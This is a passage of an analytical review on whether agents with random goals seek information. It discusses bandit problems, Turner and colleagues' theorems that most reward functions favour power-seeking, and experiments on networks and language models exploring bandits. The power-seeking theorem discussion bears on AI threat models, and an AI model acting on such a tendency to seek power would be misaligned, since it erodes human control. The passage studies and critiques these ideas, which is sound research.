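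The other difference is that Sia may care about her own acts. Gallow thinks real agents face what he calls grand-world decisions, in which an outcome includes what the agent did to bring it about. Sia might, for example, dislike looking at test results. Tarsney's outcomes could also include the agent's acts, but his argument about free information works only if the outcomes are the same whether or not the agent looks.

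Gallow's conclusion changes when choices come in sequence. Suppose Sia can take a prize today or wait for tomorrow's, with many more prizes to come. She compares today's prize with the best of the later ones, so she will probably wait. Gallow shows that this holds both for a *sophisticated* chooser, who predicts her later choices, and for a *resolute* one, who picks a complete plan and sticks to it. He concludes that random desires do produce a bias towards acts that allow more choices later on. He warns against reading this as a bias towards survival, because the same bias favours playing Russian roulette if surviving a round brings another choice and the safe option ends the game.

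The observed pull has an advantage even with Gallow's assumptions, because Sia can choose the better medicine for each result separately. Its expected value is the average of the two maxima. After a blind pull, she must choose one medicine for both results, so the expected value is the maximum of the averages, which is usually lower. Suppose her desires are independent draws from one normal distribution, and that she may care about who recovers, which medicine the second patient takes and whether she looked. She then prefers the observed pull about 58% of the time, at either cure rate.

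| What the goal can depend on | Share choosing the observed pull at 55% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|
| The number of recoveries, each counting equally | 100% | 50% |
| Which patients recover | 75% | 75% |
| Which patients recover, the second patient's medicine and whether the agent looked | 58% | 58% |

The figure is 50% because every agent in that group is indifferent and chooses at random. The top row describes the standard bandit, where rewards depend only on results and add up. There, goals converge completely on seeking information if it is useful, and otherwise not at all. Gallow is right that agents who care about their own acts are less predictable, but bandit problems exclude such agents.

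We can conclude little from either approach about information that requires giving up some immediate reward. Suppose the doctor can start with the new medicine, which gives the first patient a 50% chance of recovery, or with the established one, which cures 55% of patients. She will have the same two medicines for the next patient in either case, so Gallow's bias towards more choices doesn't favour the experiment. Tarsney's four relations don't rank the two options either. No later decision can remove the difference in the first patient's chances, so the sets of lotteries don't overlap, and relabelling the outcomes doesn't make either set a subset of the other.

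### Counting goals by swapping rewards

Turner and colleagues do have theorems about which of two costly actions most goals favour. They define the POWER of a state s as

POWER(s) = (1−γ)/γ × the average over reward functions of [V(s) − R(s)]

where V(s) is the most discounted reward an agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. Subtracting R(s) leaves only what the agent can still influence, and the factor in front keeps the number finite as γ approaches 1.

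In a problem with one state, the agent collects R(s) in every round whatever it does. V(s) is then R(s)/(1−γ) and POWER is the average of R(s), so no pull can change it. This is still true if "the last patient recovered" and "the last patient did not" are separate states. The same medicines with the same cure rates are available in both, so the two states differ only in their immediate reward, which the definition of POWER subtracts.

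The argument that most goals favour power-seeking works by swapping rewards between states. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate it with Pac-Man in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose the game ends when a ghost kills him, he eats a cherry or he eats an apple. For any utilities that make death the best ending, swapping death's utility with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best. So at least twice as many goals favour staying alive as favour dying. They call a decision procedure *retargetable* if changing its reward settings in this way redirects its choices, and they prove that retargetable procedures tend to choose from the larger set of outcomes.

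One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples is a bandit algorithm, but their result about it does not compare more informative moves with less informative ones. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player's first move can be up, down, left, right or jump. An epsilon-greedy algorithm tries these moves for a fixed number of rounds, exploring at a rate its programmers chose, learns their rewards and then picks the one that seems best. Any given set of rewards can be shuffled among the five moves. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the shuffles that make the algorithm more likely to choose one of the other four moves than "down" are at least four times as numerous as those that make "down" more likely. This is because there are four alternatives to "down", and the same result would hold for any other move singled out in its place.

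Exploration matters in their paper for a different reason. An algorithm has to explore well before changes in its rewards can have much effect. They describe DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, as too poor an explorer to leave the game's first room, so rewards placed in other rooms cannot redirect it. Exploration is therefore a precondition for the tendency to seek power, rather than something the theorem predicts.

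The swapping argument is hard to apply to belief states, even though a pull can change them. Turner and colleagues leave problems with hidden information to future work, and Turner and Tadepalli say they do not see how to apply their main theorem to such problems when there are infinitely many states. Suppose the doctor's belief about the new medicine starts at Beta(1,1). If she always prescribes the established medicine, her belief stays there. If she tries the new one, her belief moves to Beta(2,1) or Beta(1,2) with equal probability and can never return. To rank the two prescriptions, the theorem needs a relabelling of states that turns every future available after one into a future available after the other. No relabelling can turn a belief that is certain to stay the same into one that changes by chance, or the reverse.

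Turner and colleagues' theorem for agents who maximise long-run average reward doesn't help either. It compares the states an agent can end up in, and the doctor cannot guarantee that she will end up at Beta(2,1), or at any belief other than her current one. They note that irregular randomness can make their conditions hard to satisfy.

Even a successful relabelling would give the wrong kind of goal. Turner and colleagues assign rewards to states, so applying their method to belief states would reward the doctor for holding an opinion. She might get the highest reward for having seen one failure and no cures, regardless of what happened to later patients. Such a goal is possible, but in a bandit problem rewards come from results.

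Thorstad raises a broader objection to counting states. He imagines replacing an agent's single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. By the theorem, most reward functions would favour entering a large enough Dreamland. Either agents are easy to lure into harmlessness, or the number of states is poor evidence of what agents want. Counting belief states can mislead in the same way. If a medicine's packets carried random serial numbers, prescribing it would give the doctor far more distinguishable records but no more reason to prescribe it.

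### When opposite goals choose the same experiment

When getting information means giving up reward, the simplest bandits don't require a general theorem, because the possible goals can be listed. The following calculation does not appear in any of the works discussed here.

Suppose an agent gives utility x to every success and y to every failure, and adds these up over n pulls. If S pulls succeed, the total is

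x × S + y × (n − S) = (x − y) × S + y × n

The last term is the same whatever the agent does, so only the sign of x − y affects its choices. An agent with x above y behaves like the doctor, one with x below y behaves like the poisoner, and one with x equal to y does not care. A success-or-failure bandit with additive utility therefore allows only two non-trivial goals, and a draw that treats successes and failures alike makes them equally common. (A third possible result, such as partial recovery, would allow a whole range of goals.)

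The doctor and the poisoner each choose between a new medicine, about which they hold a uniform belief, and an established one that cures a known fraction λ of patients. The doctor tries the new medicine first if λ is below her break-even payoff, which is 5/9 with two patients and 13/22 with three, as calculated earlier from the Bellman equation. The poisoner counts failures as successes. This leaves the uniform belief unchanged, but the established medicine now succeeds with probability 1 − λ, so the poisoner tries the new medicine first if 1 − λ is below the same break-even payoff. Both start with the new medicine only when λ is between 4/9 and 5/9 with two patients, or between 9/22 and 13/22 with three.

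| Patients left | Both try the new medicine first if λ is between | Width of the band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4/9 and 5/9 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 9/22 and 13/22 | 0.182 |
| 4 | 48/125 and 77/125 | 0.232 |
| Endless, discount factor 0.9 | 0.297 and 0.703 | 0.406 |
| Endless, discount factor 0.99 | 0.130 and 0.870 | 0.740 |

With one patient left there is no band, and the two agents choose differently unless the medicines look equally good. This is Gallow's result for one-off choices. With more patients, the band widens by twice the information bonus, and all agents inside it that care about the results at all converge on trying the unfamiliar medicine first. Outside the band, one agent starts with the new medicine and the other with the established one, just as they would if information did not matter.

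But an agent can try the new medicine without giving up immediate reward for information. At λ = 0.55, only the doctor makes that sacrifice on the first pull. Whenever λ differs from 1/2, one of the two agents loses exactly as much immediate reward on that pull as the other gains. So if a large population of these agents all start with the new medicine, their goals converge on the same action, but at most half of them give up immediate reward on the first pull. The rest get the information as a by-product of choosing what already looks best to them.

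The band also moves as results come in, and which agent makes the sacrifice can change. The band's lower end is the new medicine's estimated cure rate minus the poisoner's information bonus, and its upper end is that estimate plus the doctor's bonus. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the established medicine cures 55%. If the first patient recovers on the new medicine, the band runs from 0.500 to 0.800, so both agents prescribe it again. This time the poisoner makes the sacrifice to learn, because the new medicine has an estimated failure rate of 33%, compared with 45% for the established one. If the first patient does not recover, the band runs from 0.200 to 0.500. The doctor then switches to the established medicine, while the poisoner prescribes the new one again without a sacrifice.

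## Experiments with networks trained on bandits

The doctor and the poisoner chose by solving the Bellman equation, whereas a neural network begins by acting more or less at random, and training makes the actions that earned reward more likely. Training might not produce a network that gives up immediate reward for information, even when the information is worth it, so researchers have to train networks and observe what they do.

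### Training a network to learn

Training a network on a single bandit would only teach it which arm of that bandit is best. *Meta-training* gives it a new bandit in every episode, so it has to learn how to find the best arm. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues meta-trained a recurrent network, whose internal memory carries over from one pull to the next. They trained it on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each, with success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After each pull, the network received its last choice, the reward and the number of the pull. They cleared its memory between bandits.

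Wang and colleagues then froze the network's weights and tested it on 300 new bandits. Because the weights could no longer change, the network could store what it learned about a new bandit only in its memory. Its regret, averaged over the best five of 100 training settings, was lower than that of Thompson sampling or UCB but higher than that of the Gittins policy. When they withheld the reward from its inputs, the network did no better than chance.

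A network trained on many random bandits, called a *meta-trained agent*, is a good test of instrumental information seeking because its designer rewards it only for total payoff. If it explores, the reason should be that exploring raised its payoff in training. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains what perfect training would produce. Training favours the policy with the highest average reward across the training bandits. Because the network never sees the true success rates, the best it can do is choose well on average over all the bandits that fit its results so far. An ideal planner solves the same problem with the Bellman equation, using the training bandits to set its starting beliefs. A perfectly trained network with enough memory would therefore explore exactly as much as that planner.

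Ortega and colleagues also describe a kind of meta-training that produces exploration for a different reason. The designer trains the network to copy an expert who already knows the best arm. The network isn't given the bandit's identity, so it learns to choose each arm with the probability that the expert would choose it, which is Thompson sampling. It tries unfamiliar arms because of uncertainty about the expert's choice, and its training doesn't use later reward.

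Networks are rarely trained on reward alone. When training on bandits, Wang and colleagues added a term to the objective that favoured unpredictable choices, and reduced it to zero by the end of training. Such a term makes a network try more arms early in training, but it does not depend on how informative those arms are.

### Matching the optimal policy

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested how close real training comes to Ortega's ideal. They used four kinds of two-armed bandit, two with success-or-failure payoffs and two with normally distributed ones. Each episode had 20 pulls, with a discount factor of 0.95. They trained ten recurrent networks on each kind, keeping a small term for unpredictability throughout, and compared their rewards with those of the Gittins policy over 500 episodes. The two were almost identical.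 (With only 20 pulls, the Gittins policy is itself only close to optimal.)

Nearly equal rewards are limited evidence of exploration, because a rule that never explores on purpose can do almost as well as one that does. In the clinical trials that Villar and colleagues simulated, a greedy rule cured only about 3% fewer patients than the Gittins rule. Mikulik and colleagues therefore also examined the networks' internals.

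Mikulik and colleagues treated each player as a machine whose internal state changes with every result and determines its next choice. The Gittins player's state is its counts of successes and failures, and the network's state is the 512 numbers in its memory. They trained a second, smaller network to translate one kind of state into the other, and checked whether play from the translated state earned the same reward.

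Translating the network's memory into counts worked well, and the Gittins policy earned almost as much using those counts as the network did. Translating counts into memory worked less well, probably because the network stores details that don't matter. Its state can depend on the order of the results, which the counts leave out, so the same counts can correspond to several states.

The test is better evidence of memory than of exploration. Even an untrained network with random weights keeps a distinct trace of every history, and the translator could often recover the counts from it about as accurately as from a trained network. A greedy learner and an optimal one also need the same counts and differ only in what they choose. The evidence that these networks explore for later reward therefore still comes mainly from how much reward they received.

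Kuo, Dabney and colleagues repeated the success-or-failure experiment in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025). Their networks also earned nearly optimal rewards, and translation again worked better in one direction. They then trained a network in two parts. The memory part learned only to predict upcoming observations and rewards, and the part that made choices learned only from reward. This network's states matched the counts much more closely in both directions.

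### Paying for an answer

Wang and colleagues also ran a more direct test, in which getting information meant giving up immediate reward. It resembles the earlier example in which a fifth slot machine revealed which of the other four paid. Each episode has eleven arms and five pulls. One of the first ten arms, chosen at random each episode, pays 5, and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh arm pays a tenth of the winning arm's number, so a payoff of 0.3 means that arm 3 is the winner.

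On the first pull, the eleventh arm yields 0.55 on average and each of the others yields 1.40. Pulling the eleventh arm first gives up 0.85 in expected reward, but the learner can then collect 5 on each of the remaining four pulls, for an expected total of 20.55. A greedy learner searches the first ten arms one by one, and its expected total is 11.00.

The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first and the winning arm every time after that. The eleventh arm never pays more than any other, so the network could not have chosen it for its payoff. Among the experiments with trained networks discussed here, this is the clearest case of a network giving up reward for information because the information led to more reward later.

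However, the result depends on details of the training. Wang and colleagues made the informative arm's payoff easy to read by giving each possible payoff its own input. When Kuo and colleagues supplied the payoff as a single number, a network trained only on reward still learned to pull the informative arm first, but did not use the information consistently. Their two-part network learned the optimal policy without being rewarded for gathering information, so the reward-only network's main difficulty seems to have been using the information it gathered.

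It can be worth buying information and then using it badly. With Wang's payoffs and five pulls, suppose a network buys the answer, goes to the winning arm on a fraction u of its later pulls and gets 1 on the rest. Its expected total is

0.55 + 4 × (1 + 4u) = 4.55 + 16u

This is more than the greedy learner's 11.00 whenever u is above about 0.40.

### Shorter blocks and smaller memories

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, asked under what conditions a network explores without being told to. They proposed three: the same problem must recur, the network must remember earlier results, and training must give early choices credit for later rewards. They then removed each condition in turn.

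Rentschler and Roberts fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a language model with about three billion parameters, to estimate the value of pulling each of three success-or-failure arms. The input was a record of recent pulls and rewards. The network always pulled the arm with the highest estimated value, and its training included no exploration bonus. Each bandit lasted for a *block* of random length. After every pull, a new bandit replaced the old one with probability 1/n, so blocks averaged n pulls. They scored each learner on a scale where 0 is the reward from random choices and 1 is the reward from always knowing the best arm.

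| Mean block length | Epsilon-greedy | Thompson sampling | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.499 | 0.614 | 0.704 |
| 10 | 0.354 | 0.339 | 0.509 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.092 | 0.325 |
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.066 | 0.043 |

The last score has a margin of error of 0.130, so it is indistinguishable from zero. The score also depended on the size of the network's memory, though less smoothly. In blocks averaging 30 pulls, the network scored 0.704 with a memory of 1,024 tokens (the units in which a language model reads its input), 0.792 with 256, 0.547 with 64 and −0.052 with 32. Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears without recurring problems or without memory.

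The conclusion is plausible, but these scores can't establish it, because Rentschler and Roberts measured exploration mainly by reward. When n is 1, every pull is on a new bandit, so no policy can beat random choice on average, and even an ideal explorer would score zero. A network with almost no memory can't return to a good arm, so its reward falls sharply whether or not it tries unfamiliar arms.

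A learner can get a good score without ever pulling an arm that looks worse than another. Suppose the three success rates are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a greedy learner has two pulls. Its first pull is a guess. If that succeeds, it repeats the arm, which has a 2/3 chance of another success. If it fails, the learner switches to an arm with a 1/2 chance. Its average on the second pull is 7/12, compared with 1/2 for random choice and 3/4 for always knowing the best arm, which gives it a score of one third.

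### Exploration with nothing to gain later

In the third condition, Rentschler and Roberts set the discount factor between pulls to zero, so that training counted only the reward from the current pull. This removes any reason to give up reward for information, so they expected exploration to vanish. Instead, they report that the network kept exploring with no appreciable loss of reward, though they give no score for this condition. Its choices varied widely at first and became more consistent as it saw more results.

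Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the network was doing something close to Thompson sampling by accident. A network trained on immediate reward should estimate each arm's average payoff, and pulling the arm with the highest estimate would make it a greedy learner. But the estimates may shift with irrelevant details of the long record in its input. If they shift more for arms with little evidence, they behave like random draws from a posterior distribution over each arm's average payoff, and always choosing the arm with the highest draw is Thompson sampling. They call this *pseudo-Thompson sampling* and acknowledge that they have no theory establishing it.

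If they are right, a network's exploration is poor evidence that it explores for a purpose. The earlier arm with two successes in five pulls had an 18% chance of being the best of three. A learner whose estimates vary in this way would pull that arm about 18% of the time, even on the last pull, when it can no longer use what it learns. The variation can lead to better choices later, but the learner doesn't explore for that reason. The same variation could explain some or all of the exploration in the networks that Rentschler and Roberts did train on later rewards.

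Greedy choice is another possible explanation. At the start of a block, a plain greedy learner has no reason to prefer one arm, so small accidents decide its first pulls, and its choices settle down as the arms' results diverge. Rentschler and Roberts measured variety by running the network repeatedly on the same bandit, each time after filling its input with a different record of random pulls. These records could have broken the ties differently in each run. One would expect early variety followed by consistency from pseudo-Thompson sampling, greedy choice and deliberate exploration alike.

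Choices on the last pull would help to separate these, as they would for a UCB learner. But Rentschler and Roberts's design has no identifiable last pull, because a block is equally likely to end after any pull. Wang and colleagues' two-armed bandits would allow the check, because they had a fixed length and the network received the number of each pull.

Credit for later rewards did matter in the second task, Frozen Lake, where the network has to cross a grid to a goal without falling into holes. Raising the discount factor between attempts from zero to 0.9 increased the score from 0.408 to 0.670. This is better evidence that some of the exploration served later reward, but Frozen Lake is not a bandit problem, because each move changes where the network can go next.

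Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, show how hard it is to infer a method from rewards. They studied transformers (the type of network behind most language models) that learn to predict good choices from a record of earlier pulls. According to theory, ideal training of this kind produces Thompson sampling. Chen and colleagues checked two things that must be true of any Thompson sampler:

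- Sorting the record by reward must not change the probability of choosing each arm, because the counts stay the same.
- The average of the network's future probabilities, over continuations that it generates itself, must equal its present probability, just as a test leaves the doctor's estimate unchanged on average.

The networks failed almost all of these tests. One variant nevertheless earned nearly the same rewards as Thompson sampling on bandits with normally distributed payoffs, which shows that two learners can earn similar rewards while choosing differently. Changing the design so that order could not matter fixed the first problem but not the second. Each test used 5,000 samples, which can reveal even small departures from Thompson sampling, so the networks may still approximate it. They also learned by prediction, whereas Rentschler and Roberts trained theirs on reward, so the study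 doesn't refute pseudo-Thompson sampling.

### When exploring costs reward from the start

In Rentschler and Roberts's bandits, trying another arm often doesn't lower the expected immediate reward, because the arms look alike at first and a failure makes switching attractive. In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) built a bandit in which exploring does lower it, starting with the first pull. The bandit has ten arms and allows 100 pulls. The first arm always gives a reward of 0.5. Each of the other nine has an average reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and every pull adds some noise.

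Exploration is clearly worthwhile here. Trying each of the nine uncertain arms once gives up 4.5 in expected reward, but the best of them yields about 1.5 per pull on average. Even if noise sometimes leads it to the wrong arm, the learner has about 90 pulls left to benefit from exploring.

Norman and Clune trained five networks to maximize total reward using RL², the standard method, which is essentially the one Wang and colleagues used. Four of the networks learned to pull only the sure arm, for a total reward of exactly 50. The fifth did better but still poorly. Norman and Clune then repeated the experiment with a sure arm that gave a reward of 0, so that trying the other arms did not lower the reward on average.

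| Learner | Total reward, sure arm pays 0.5 | Total reward, sure arm pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on total reward | 56.1 | 117.9 |
| UCB | 116.8 | 116.1 |
| Thompson sampling | 123.3 | 122.7 |
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 128.4 |

Raising the sure arm's payoff cut the networks' reward by more than half, even though a learner that plays well can only gain when one arm improves and the others stay the same. More training doesn't seem likely to fix this, since these networks trained for 40 hours, twice as long as First-Explore.

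Norman and Clune attribute the failure to the order in which a network learns. At first, the network can't reliably return to a good arm after finding one, so exploring lowers its total reward and training makes it explore less. The network then gets little practice at using what it finds, so exploring never starts to increase its reward.

The example of the doctor with two patients left shows how reliably a learner must remember results before exploration is worthwhile. Trying the new medicine instead of the 55% one lowered her expected number of cures by 0.050 on the first patient and raised it by 0.058 on the second. If she falls back on the established medicine when she forgets the result, the experiment is worthwhile only if she remembers at least six times in seven. A beginner who forgets more often than that, and who learns only from the number of cures, would learn to stop experimenting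 before she learned to remember.

First-Explore, Norman and Clune's method, avoids the trap by training two policies. One learns to earn as much as possible from the record so far. The other learns to make pulls that help the first earn more, and its own payoffs don't count. After training, Norman and Clune choose the number of exploratory pulls that gives the highest total reward. The method works very well, but the designers gave one policy the job of exploring, so its success can't show that reward alone leads a network to explore.

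Rentschler and Roberts's networks may have escaped the trap because all their training data came from random pulls. Even a network with little tendency to explore saw the results of pulling every arm and could learn how to use them. Their experiment therefore shows what a network can learn from exploration that somebody else has provided. Norman and Clune's networks had to generate their own experience, which is a harder test of whether a learner comes to seek information by itself. Wang and colleagues' network also generated its own experience, and it learned to give up 0.85 in reward for an answer, perhaps partly because its training strongly encouraged unpredictable choices early on.

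Whether a network falls into the trap should also depend on its goal. If Norman and Clune trained a second network on the bandit with the 0.5 arm but rewarded it for low payoffs, the sure arm would look worse than the others. Trying the other arms would then raise the network's reward from the first pull, so training would encourage exploration. Each network would gain a great deal from finding the best arm for its goal, but probably only the second would learn to look for it.

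## Tests of large language models on bandits

Meta-trained agents practise on thousands of bandits before testing, whereas a general-purpose language model such as GPT-4 is given only a written description of a bandit, for example five buttons with unknown payoffs and an instruction to collect as much reward as possible. If the model tries the buttons before settling on one, it may have worked out that it should explore without being trained to do so. But its training text covers bandit algorithms extensively, so it may only be repeating textbook advice.

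### Five buttons and a written prompt

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tests three models from 2023, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, on this problem. In the main version, one arm has a success rate of 0.6 and the other four have 0.4, and most runs last 100 pulls. Before each pull, the model receives a description of the problem, including the total number of pulls, and a record of its results so far. Its weights never change, so it can learn only from this text.

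The researchers varied the prompt in five ways, which gave 32 prompts. They presented the arms as buttons or as advertisements, and either hinted at the need to balance exploration and exploitation or didn't mention it. They listed every past result or summarised the results as a count and an average for each arm. They asked the model for a single arm or for a probability for each arm, and either let it reason step by step or asked for the answer alone. Because GPT-4 was slow and expensive to run, their main comparison tested it on only ten combinations of prompt and settings, with ten runs each.

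Most of the failures were what Krishnamurthy and colleagues call *suffix failures*, in which the model never picks the best arm again after a certain point in the run. In these runs, the model settled on another arm early. With the basic prompt (buttons, no hint, a full list of results, no reasoning), GPT-4 failed this way in more than 60% of 20 longer runs of 500 pulls each. A model stuck on a 0.4 arm for that long gets about 100 fewer successes than it would from the best arm.

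The next table covers 100 pulls. A suffix failure means the learner never picked the best arm in the second half. The last column gives the share of pulls on which the learner chose the arm with the highest average so far.

| Learner | Suffix failures | Pulls of the leading arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 52% |
| with a hint to explore | 70% | 59% |
| with a summary | 60% | 99% |
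| with a request to reason | 50% | 78% |
| with hint, summary and request to reason | 30% | 93% |
| the same, with a second reminder to reason | 0% | 69% |
| Greedy learner | 48% | 100% |
| UCB | 2% | 76% |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 62% |

With ten runs per prompt, the difference between 50% and 70% means little. The last GPT-4 prompt still worked in a larger test of 40 runs and 200 pulls, where 3% of runs were suffix failures. It was the only combination of model and prompt that worked. When the prompt asked GPT-4 for probabilities instead of an arm, the model usually made the opposite mistake, spreading its pulls almost evenly to the end.

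The successful prompt included the hint, and none of the ten combinations was the same prompt without the hint. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 could explore when given a hint to do so. In the main comparison, no prompt that mentioned only reward produced good exploration.

### How much the instructions give away

In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) compared two wordings of the instruction. Their "implicit" prompt told the model to maximise total reward by pulling the arm with the highest probability of success. Their "explicit" prompt told it to maximise total reward "by finding out which arm has the highest probability of success". They gave both prompts to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5, on bandits with three or five arms and success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

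The explicit prompt lowered regret significantly, and GPT-4 did best with it. With the implicit prompt, the models often committed early to an inferior arm. On two-armed bandits, the prompted GPT-4 was competitive with UCB and Thompson sampling when the success rates differed by 0.4 or more, but did poorly when they differed by 0.2.

Sasso and colleagues conclude that the models don't infer the need to explore without direct instruction. I think their comparison of the implicit and explicit prompts doesn't clearly support this, because a model could reasonably read the implicit prompt's "pull the arm with the highest probability of success" as an order to be greedy. The explicit prompt makes seeking information part of the task, so a model that obeys it gives no evidence that it would seek information for the sake of reward.

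Calling the problem a bandit in the prompt can affect whether a model explores. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave three-armed bandits to OLMo 3.1 32B, Qwen3 32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In three versions of the prompt, they described the task as a multi-armed bandit problem, choosing fields to farm, or recommending clothes. OLMo hardly explored unless the prompt called the problem a bandit. With meaningless strings as labels, its regret was 0.29 in the bandit version and 0.47 in each of the other two, on a scale from 0 (always pulling the best arm) to 1 (always pulling the worst). Qwen and Gemini explored in all three versions. Qwen's regret was 0.15 or 0.16 and Gemini's was 0.15, about the same as UCB.

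### Low regret without much exploration

If prompts are unreliable, one could fine-tune a model (train it further) on bandits and check whether its regret falls. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen 2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. The models were trained on five-armed bandits of 50 pulls and tested on 300 pulls, always with a summary of their results.

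They compared several kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model copied worked examples of the UCB calculation. In reinforcement learning, it received either the bandit's own reward, a score based on the chosen arm's true average, or a point each time its choice matched UCB's. All of these lowered the 7B model's regret to about the level of standard algorithms, and the improvement carried over to the longer runs. The 3B model improved when it learned from UCB, but not when it learned from the task's rewards alone.

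The table shows the 7B model over 300 pulls, on arms with normally distributed payoffs. Suffix failures cover the second half of the run.

| Learner | Average reward | Pulls of the leading arm | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.01 | 98.3% | 25.0% |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 85.2% | 0% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 95.4% | 4.7% |
| Model before fine-tuning | 0.79 | 65.4% | 0% |
| Model copying UCB examples | 1.05 | 95.5% | 6.2% |
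| Model trained on reward | 1.01 | 91.7% | 4.7% |
| Model trained to match UCB | 1.05 | 97.0% | 9.4% |

The greedy learner collected as much reward on average as the model trained on reward, though it lost the best arm in a quarter of its runs. Its good runs, in which it found the best arm early and stayed with it, made up for the bad ones. As with the meta-trained networks, average reward can't show whether a learner seeks information. Similarly, in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' shorter runs, GPT-4 with the basic prompt collected a median of about 53 successes in 100 pulls, against about 49 for Thompson sampling, even though half of GPT-4's runs were suffix failures.

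Chen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes the model more short-sighted. Fine-tuning did make it greedier, raising the share of pulls on the leading arm from 65% to more than 90%. The evidence on suffix failures is weaker. Each figure comes from 64 runs, so 9.4% is six runs and 4.7% is three. The model trained on reward abandoned the best arm no more often than UCB did. The original model never abandoned it, but that was because it scattered its pulls and never settled on any arm, which also gave it the lowest reward in the table. An absence of suffix failures therefore isn't evidence of information seeking.

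The model that earned points for matching UCB shows how the greediness arises. Late in a run UCB nearly always picks the leading arm, so the model can earn most of its points by doing the same. In 98% of its written reasoning, it used a formula close to UCB's but with one change. UCB's bonus on a neglected arm keeps growing, but the model's bonus depends only on the pulls of that arm:

0.5 × √(ln(n + 1) / n)

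For an arm that has been pulled ten times, UCB's bonus with the same constant grows from 0.31 at pull 50 to 0.38 at pull 300. The model's bonus stays at 0.24 until the model pulls the arm again, so the model can abandon a good arm forever. A learner that follows the Gittins index can also do this, but an optimal learner should seldom do it early in a run of 300 undiscounted pulls.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model explore more. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2 2B on ten-armed bandits of 50 pulls. Before training, the model tended to repeat whichever arm appeared most often in its record, even a bad one. Training on reward at first reduced the share of arms it tried, then raised it to 12 percentage points above the starting level. This is compatible with the Qwen result, because Qwen initially scattered its choices among the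 arms, and training moved both models towards choices that earned more reward. Adding a bonus of 1 for each untried arm raised Gemma's coverage much further, from 50% of the arms to 70%, but the bonus rewarded exploration directly.

Exploration can also come from outside the model. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) changed how Llama 3.1 8B picks an action without changing its weights. The model lists several candidate actions, and the program scores each by the probability the model assigns to its wording, then draws one at random. Early in the run the draw ignores the scores, and later it nearly always picks the highest-scoring action. Over 20 runs of 500 pulls, this method cut suffix failures from 90% to zero and regret from 90.0 to 28.7, compared with regret of 25.7 for Thompson sampling and 17.6 for UCB.

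The schedule supplies the exploration here, but randomness alone produced most of the same improvement. Raising the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 0 to 1.5 also removed every suffix failure and cut regret to 34.6.

### Why a model abandons the best arm

There are at least three possible reasons. The model may place no value on information, and so pick whatever looks best now. It may fail to track its uncertainty, either by losing count of the results or by treating two successes in five pulls like 400 in 1,000. Or it may work out the right choice and then make a different one.

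Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested part of the tracking problem without exploration. They showed each model a finished record, with equally many results for each of five arms, and asked which arm had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often got this wrong, especially with long records and close averages. A model that can't identify the arm with the highest average will play a bandit badly however much it values information, so these errors explain some of the failures from 2024. Such findings date quickly, since GPT-5 mini answered every puzzle correctly.

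Bad arithmetic can't fully explain GPT-4's suffix failures. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues supplied the counts and averages, with no hint and no reasoning, GPT-4 picked the leading arm on 99% of its pulls, almost exactly as a greedy learner would, and still had suffix failures in six runs out of ten. That suggests its choices gave no weight to gaining information, or at least none to later pulls when it had to answer at once. Having to track results still mattered when the prompt included the hint and the reminders to reason. Over 200 pulls, replacing the summary with the full list of results raised suffix failures from 3% to 12% (from about one run in 40 to about five).

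Schmied and colleagues found a clear case of a model not carrying out a plan. They told Gemma 2 27B to write out the UCB rule, calculate the values and act on them. Its calculation identified the right arm in 87% of cases. But even after a correct calculation, it usually picked the best of the arms it had already tried (58% of the time in the main analysis, 64% according to the paper's introduction). It picked the arm with the highest UCB value only 21% of the time. The prompt had supplied a rule that assigns value to information and the model had calculated the values correctly, so neither of the other two explanations fits.

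Left to itself with ten arms, the same model tried only about six or seven, and hardly any new ones after the first ten pulls. When Schmied and colleagues had it try every arm once at the start, it nearly matched UCB, so it could use information that it would not have gathered on its own.

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, divided the process further by running Thompson sampling with three separate calls to GPT-4o: one to update the beliefs after each result, one to make the draws and one to pick the arm with the highest draw. They used five arms and 100 pulls, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues did, with 20 runs per setting.

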